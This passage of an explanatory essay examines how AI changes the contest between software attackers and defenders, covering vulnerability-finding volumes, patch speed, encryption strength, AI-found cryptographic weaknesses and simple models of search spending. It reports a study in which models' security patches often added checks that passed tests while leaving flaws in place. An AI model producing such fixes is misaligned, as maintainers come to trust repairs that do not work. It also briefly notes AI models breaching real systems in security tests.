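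Even 12 per cent leaves most of the reported flaws open, mainly because the work depends on people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. When reports are sent unchecked, maintainers have to check them instead. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of the project's reports by November. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as minor.

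AI can also write fixes, but a fix can look right and still be wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from mid-2026 to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known way in without changing how the program behaved. They often repaired only part of the faulty code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, but a bad fix is worse than no fix if people stop looking because they think the flaw is gone.

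Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. This could be because defenders are finding flaws first, or because many of the flaws are too minor to be worth an attack.

### Price and delay

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher thought in July 2026 that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By autumn, attackers were catching up. On 24 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses was new, and *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the officials' view that basic good practice can prevent nearly everything they had seen.

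So good defences existed, and they would have stopped most of the attacks, but many victims didn't have them in place. A defence can be cheap to copy and still arrive too late. If *r* is the number of flaws that attackers learn of in a year and *D* is the number of days each stays open, the average number of flaws open to attack is

*r* × *D*/365.

| Flaws per year | Days each flaw stays open | Flaws open on an average day |
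|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73 | 10 |
| 100 | 73 | 20 |
| 100 | 36.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 |

The price of a fix doesn't appear in this formula, so a lower price helps only if it leads defenders to install fixes sooner. If attackers learn of twice as many flaws, defenders have to install fixes in half the time to stay as safe as before, even if the fixes are free.

Attackers can already exploit newly catalogued software flaws within a day. VulnCheck's *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of a program that clinics use for health records. Attackers began to exploit five flaws on the decoys within 24 hours of the flaws receiving catalogue numbers on 8 November. On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to install fixes within hours and to expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The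 advice came just after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built.

Installing fixes quickly can also cause problems. Johnson reports that US policymakers were worried about outages that seemed partly due to the mass installation of fixes for flaws found with AI. A company that installs every fix at once may break its own systems, but if it tests each fix for a month first, it remains exposed during that month.

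David Chismon of the NCSC thinks this gives attackers an advantage in using AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains his reasoning. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt does its owner little harm. A defending program works on live systems, where success is hard to measure and a mistake can cause the outage the program was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it.

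That advantage may be temporary. Chismon calls safe automatic defence an unsolved problem, and his agency is working on it. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 were also easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

The cost of good practice also depends on what an organisation already has. Sending out a fix costs almost nothing, but a hospital with 20-year-old machines may have to replace them before it can install one. For such organisations, the defences that would have stopped the attacks were expensive. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

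### Encryption, the best case

Encryption comes closest to a defence that needs little computation to use but far more than an attacker can manage to break. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table is based on an attacker that tries a trillion keys a second.

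| Key length | Possible keys | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | Half a second |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 107 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5 billion billion years |

A longer encryption key makes data much harder for an attacker to decrypt, with little extra work for the owner. No shell or poison gives an animal nearly as much added protection for so little effort. AES, a widely used method, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes about 40 per cent more work and multiplies the number of guesses an attacker needs by 3.4 × 10³⁸.

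But the table assumes that the attacker has to guess. Much of the encryption on the internet also has to let strangers agree on a secret key, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and seem hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but every published method for recovering them from the product is very slow on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that it must be slow. If someone found a shortcut that made a 128-bit lock as weak as a 40-bit one, the time to break it would fall from billions of billions of years to half a second, while the owner would still use as much computing as before to maintain it.

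In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and were there from the start. The companies do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so readers can't tell from the statement how much easier an attack has become.

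The discovery shows that a defence can suddenly become easier to break while still taking as many resources to maintain. Engineers had treated the affected algorithms as strong because years of attempts had failed to break them, which was good evidence about the attackers of the time but weaker evidence about a new kind of attacker. Similarly, snakes became able to eat newts through a few changes that made them resistant to a poison with a single target. But a resistant snake can pass its resistance only to its young, while anyone who learns a mathematical shortcut can use it against every system that relies on the same problem.

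Foresight helped the defenders, though. The US standards agency NIST had already published replacement algorithms to protect against quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. The replacements rely on different mathematics, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. No lineage could have evolved a second defence against a predator that didn't exist yet. The defenders were also lucky that replacements meant for one threat protected against another.

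Delay is again the main problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their encryption several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take much longer. An attacker can also store encrypted messages today and read them once there is a way to decrypt them, and replacing the algorithm later won't protect those messages.

*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports two official US warnings on 2 December. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, while a statement by three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if attackers would need time to find the weaknesses themselves. But the two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so others with strong models may too.

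The case also gives some support to the idea that competitors can cooperate on defence. Two rival companies reported their findings, agreed with the government on what to disclose, and restricted access to the details. The people involved worked at well-known companies that the government could easily reach, so the example is weaker evidence about anonymous agents with nothing to lose.

A very strong defence at one point shifts attacks to weaker points, as the diatoms' shells led the copepods to eat other food. Even unbroken encryption hasn't made attackers give up. When AI models from several companies got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most used basic means such as exposed login details.

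### What cheaper search does to spending

AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws, but that doesn't necessarily make security cheaper. Suppose an attacker who is first to find a flaw in a shared program takes 1,000 units from its users, but nobody loses anything if a defender finds it first. Each side's chance of being first equals its share of all the searching, and each spends the amount that serves it best, given what the other spends.

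| Who can search ten times more cheaply | Each side spends | Chance that the attacker is first | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 250 | 50% | 250 |
| Both sides | 250 | 50% | 250 |
| Defenders only | 83 | 9% | 8 |
| Attackers only | 83 | 91% | 826 |

If AI helps both sides equally, each searches ten times as much for the same money, and neither is better off. Their chances would still be even if each spent only 25. If AI mainly helps defenders, attackers gain almost nothing and both sides spend less. So the outcome depends more on which side AI helps than on how much cheaper it makes search.

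### Defence that spreads fast enough

Defenders may well end up with the advantage, because they can search a program for flaws before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. They can also share the work. If 10,000 companies use the same program and split 250 units of searching equally, each does 0.025 units, although each has some reason to leave the searching to the others.

Searching for flaws may also use them up. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, defenders find and fix a fifth of those that remain each year, and new code adds 50. The number falls until it reaches 250, where fixes and additions balance. If defenders fix half each year, the number falls to 100. If AI also checks new code so well that only 5 flaws a year get through, the number falls to 10. Former US official Rob Joyce compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the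 brush that feeds such fires.

On this view, the rise in attacks in late 2026 is temporary, because attackers are exploiting flaws left unrepaired for decades. Once automatic updates close new flaws within hours, an attacker who finds one will have little time to use it. Enforcement and backups reduce the return further. Agents can also earn money honestly, so the return on attacks doesn't have to reach zero before their owners switch to something else. A few attackers would probably remain, but theft would no longer be a good way for most agents to make money.

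### Spending more to stand still

The other possibility is that AI keeps helping both sides about equally. Attackers and defenders use the same models to search for flaws, and both can get cheap open models. Each improvement then leads to more searching without making anyone safer. As agents hold more money and do more important work, flaws become more valuable and both sides spend more on finding them. In the example, if a flaw were worth 10,000 units instead of 1,000, each side would spend 2,500.

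Biological arms races often stop because a heavier shell or a larger claw interferes with an animal's other functions. AI agents searching for flaws have no such bodily limit, so they can keep adding computing power as long as the extra search is worth its cost. As the supply of computing power grows, both sides can search more.

Such a contest would meet the conditions for lock-in better than most contests in nature do. An agent that stopped searching for its own flaws would soon lose to one that hadn't. Both sides would do better if both searched less. An owner can switch off a defence in seconds, but rivals can resume their attacks just as quickly, so the owner would have to keep paying for the defence even in years when nobody attacked.
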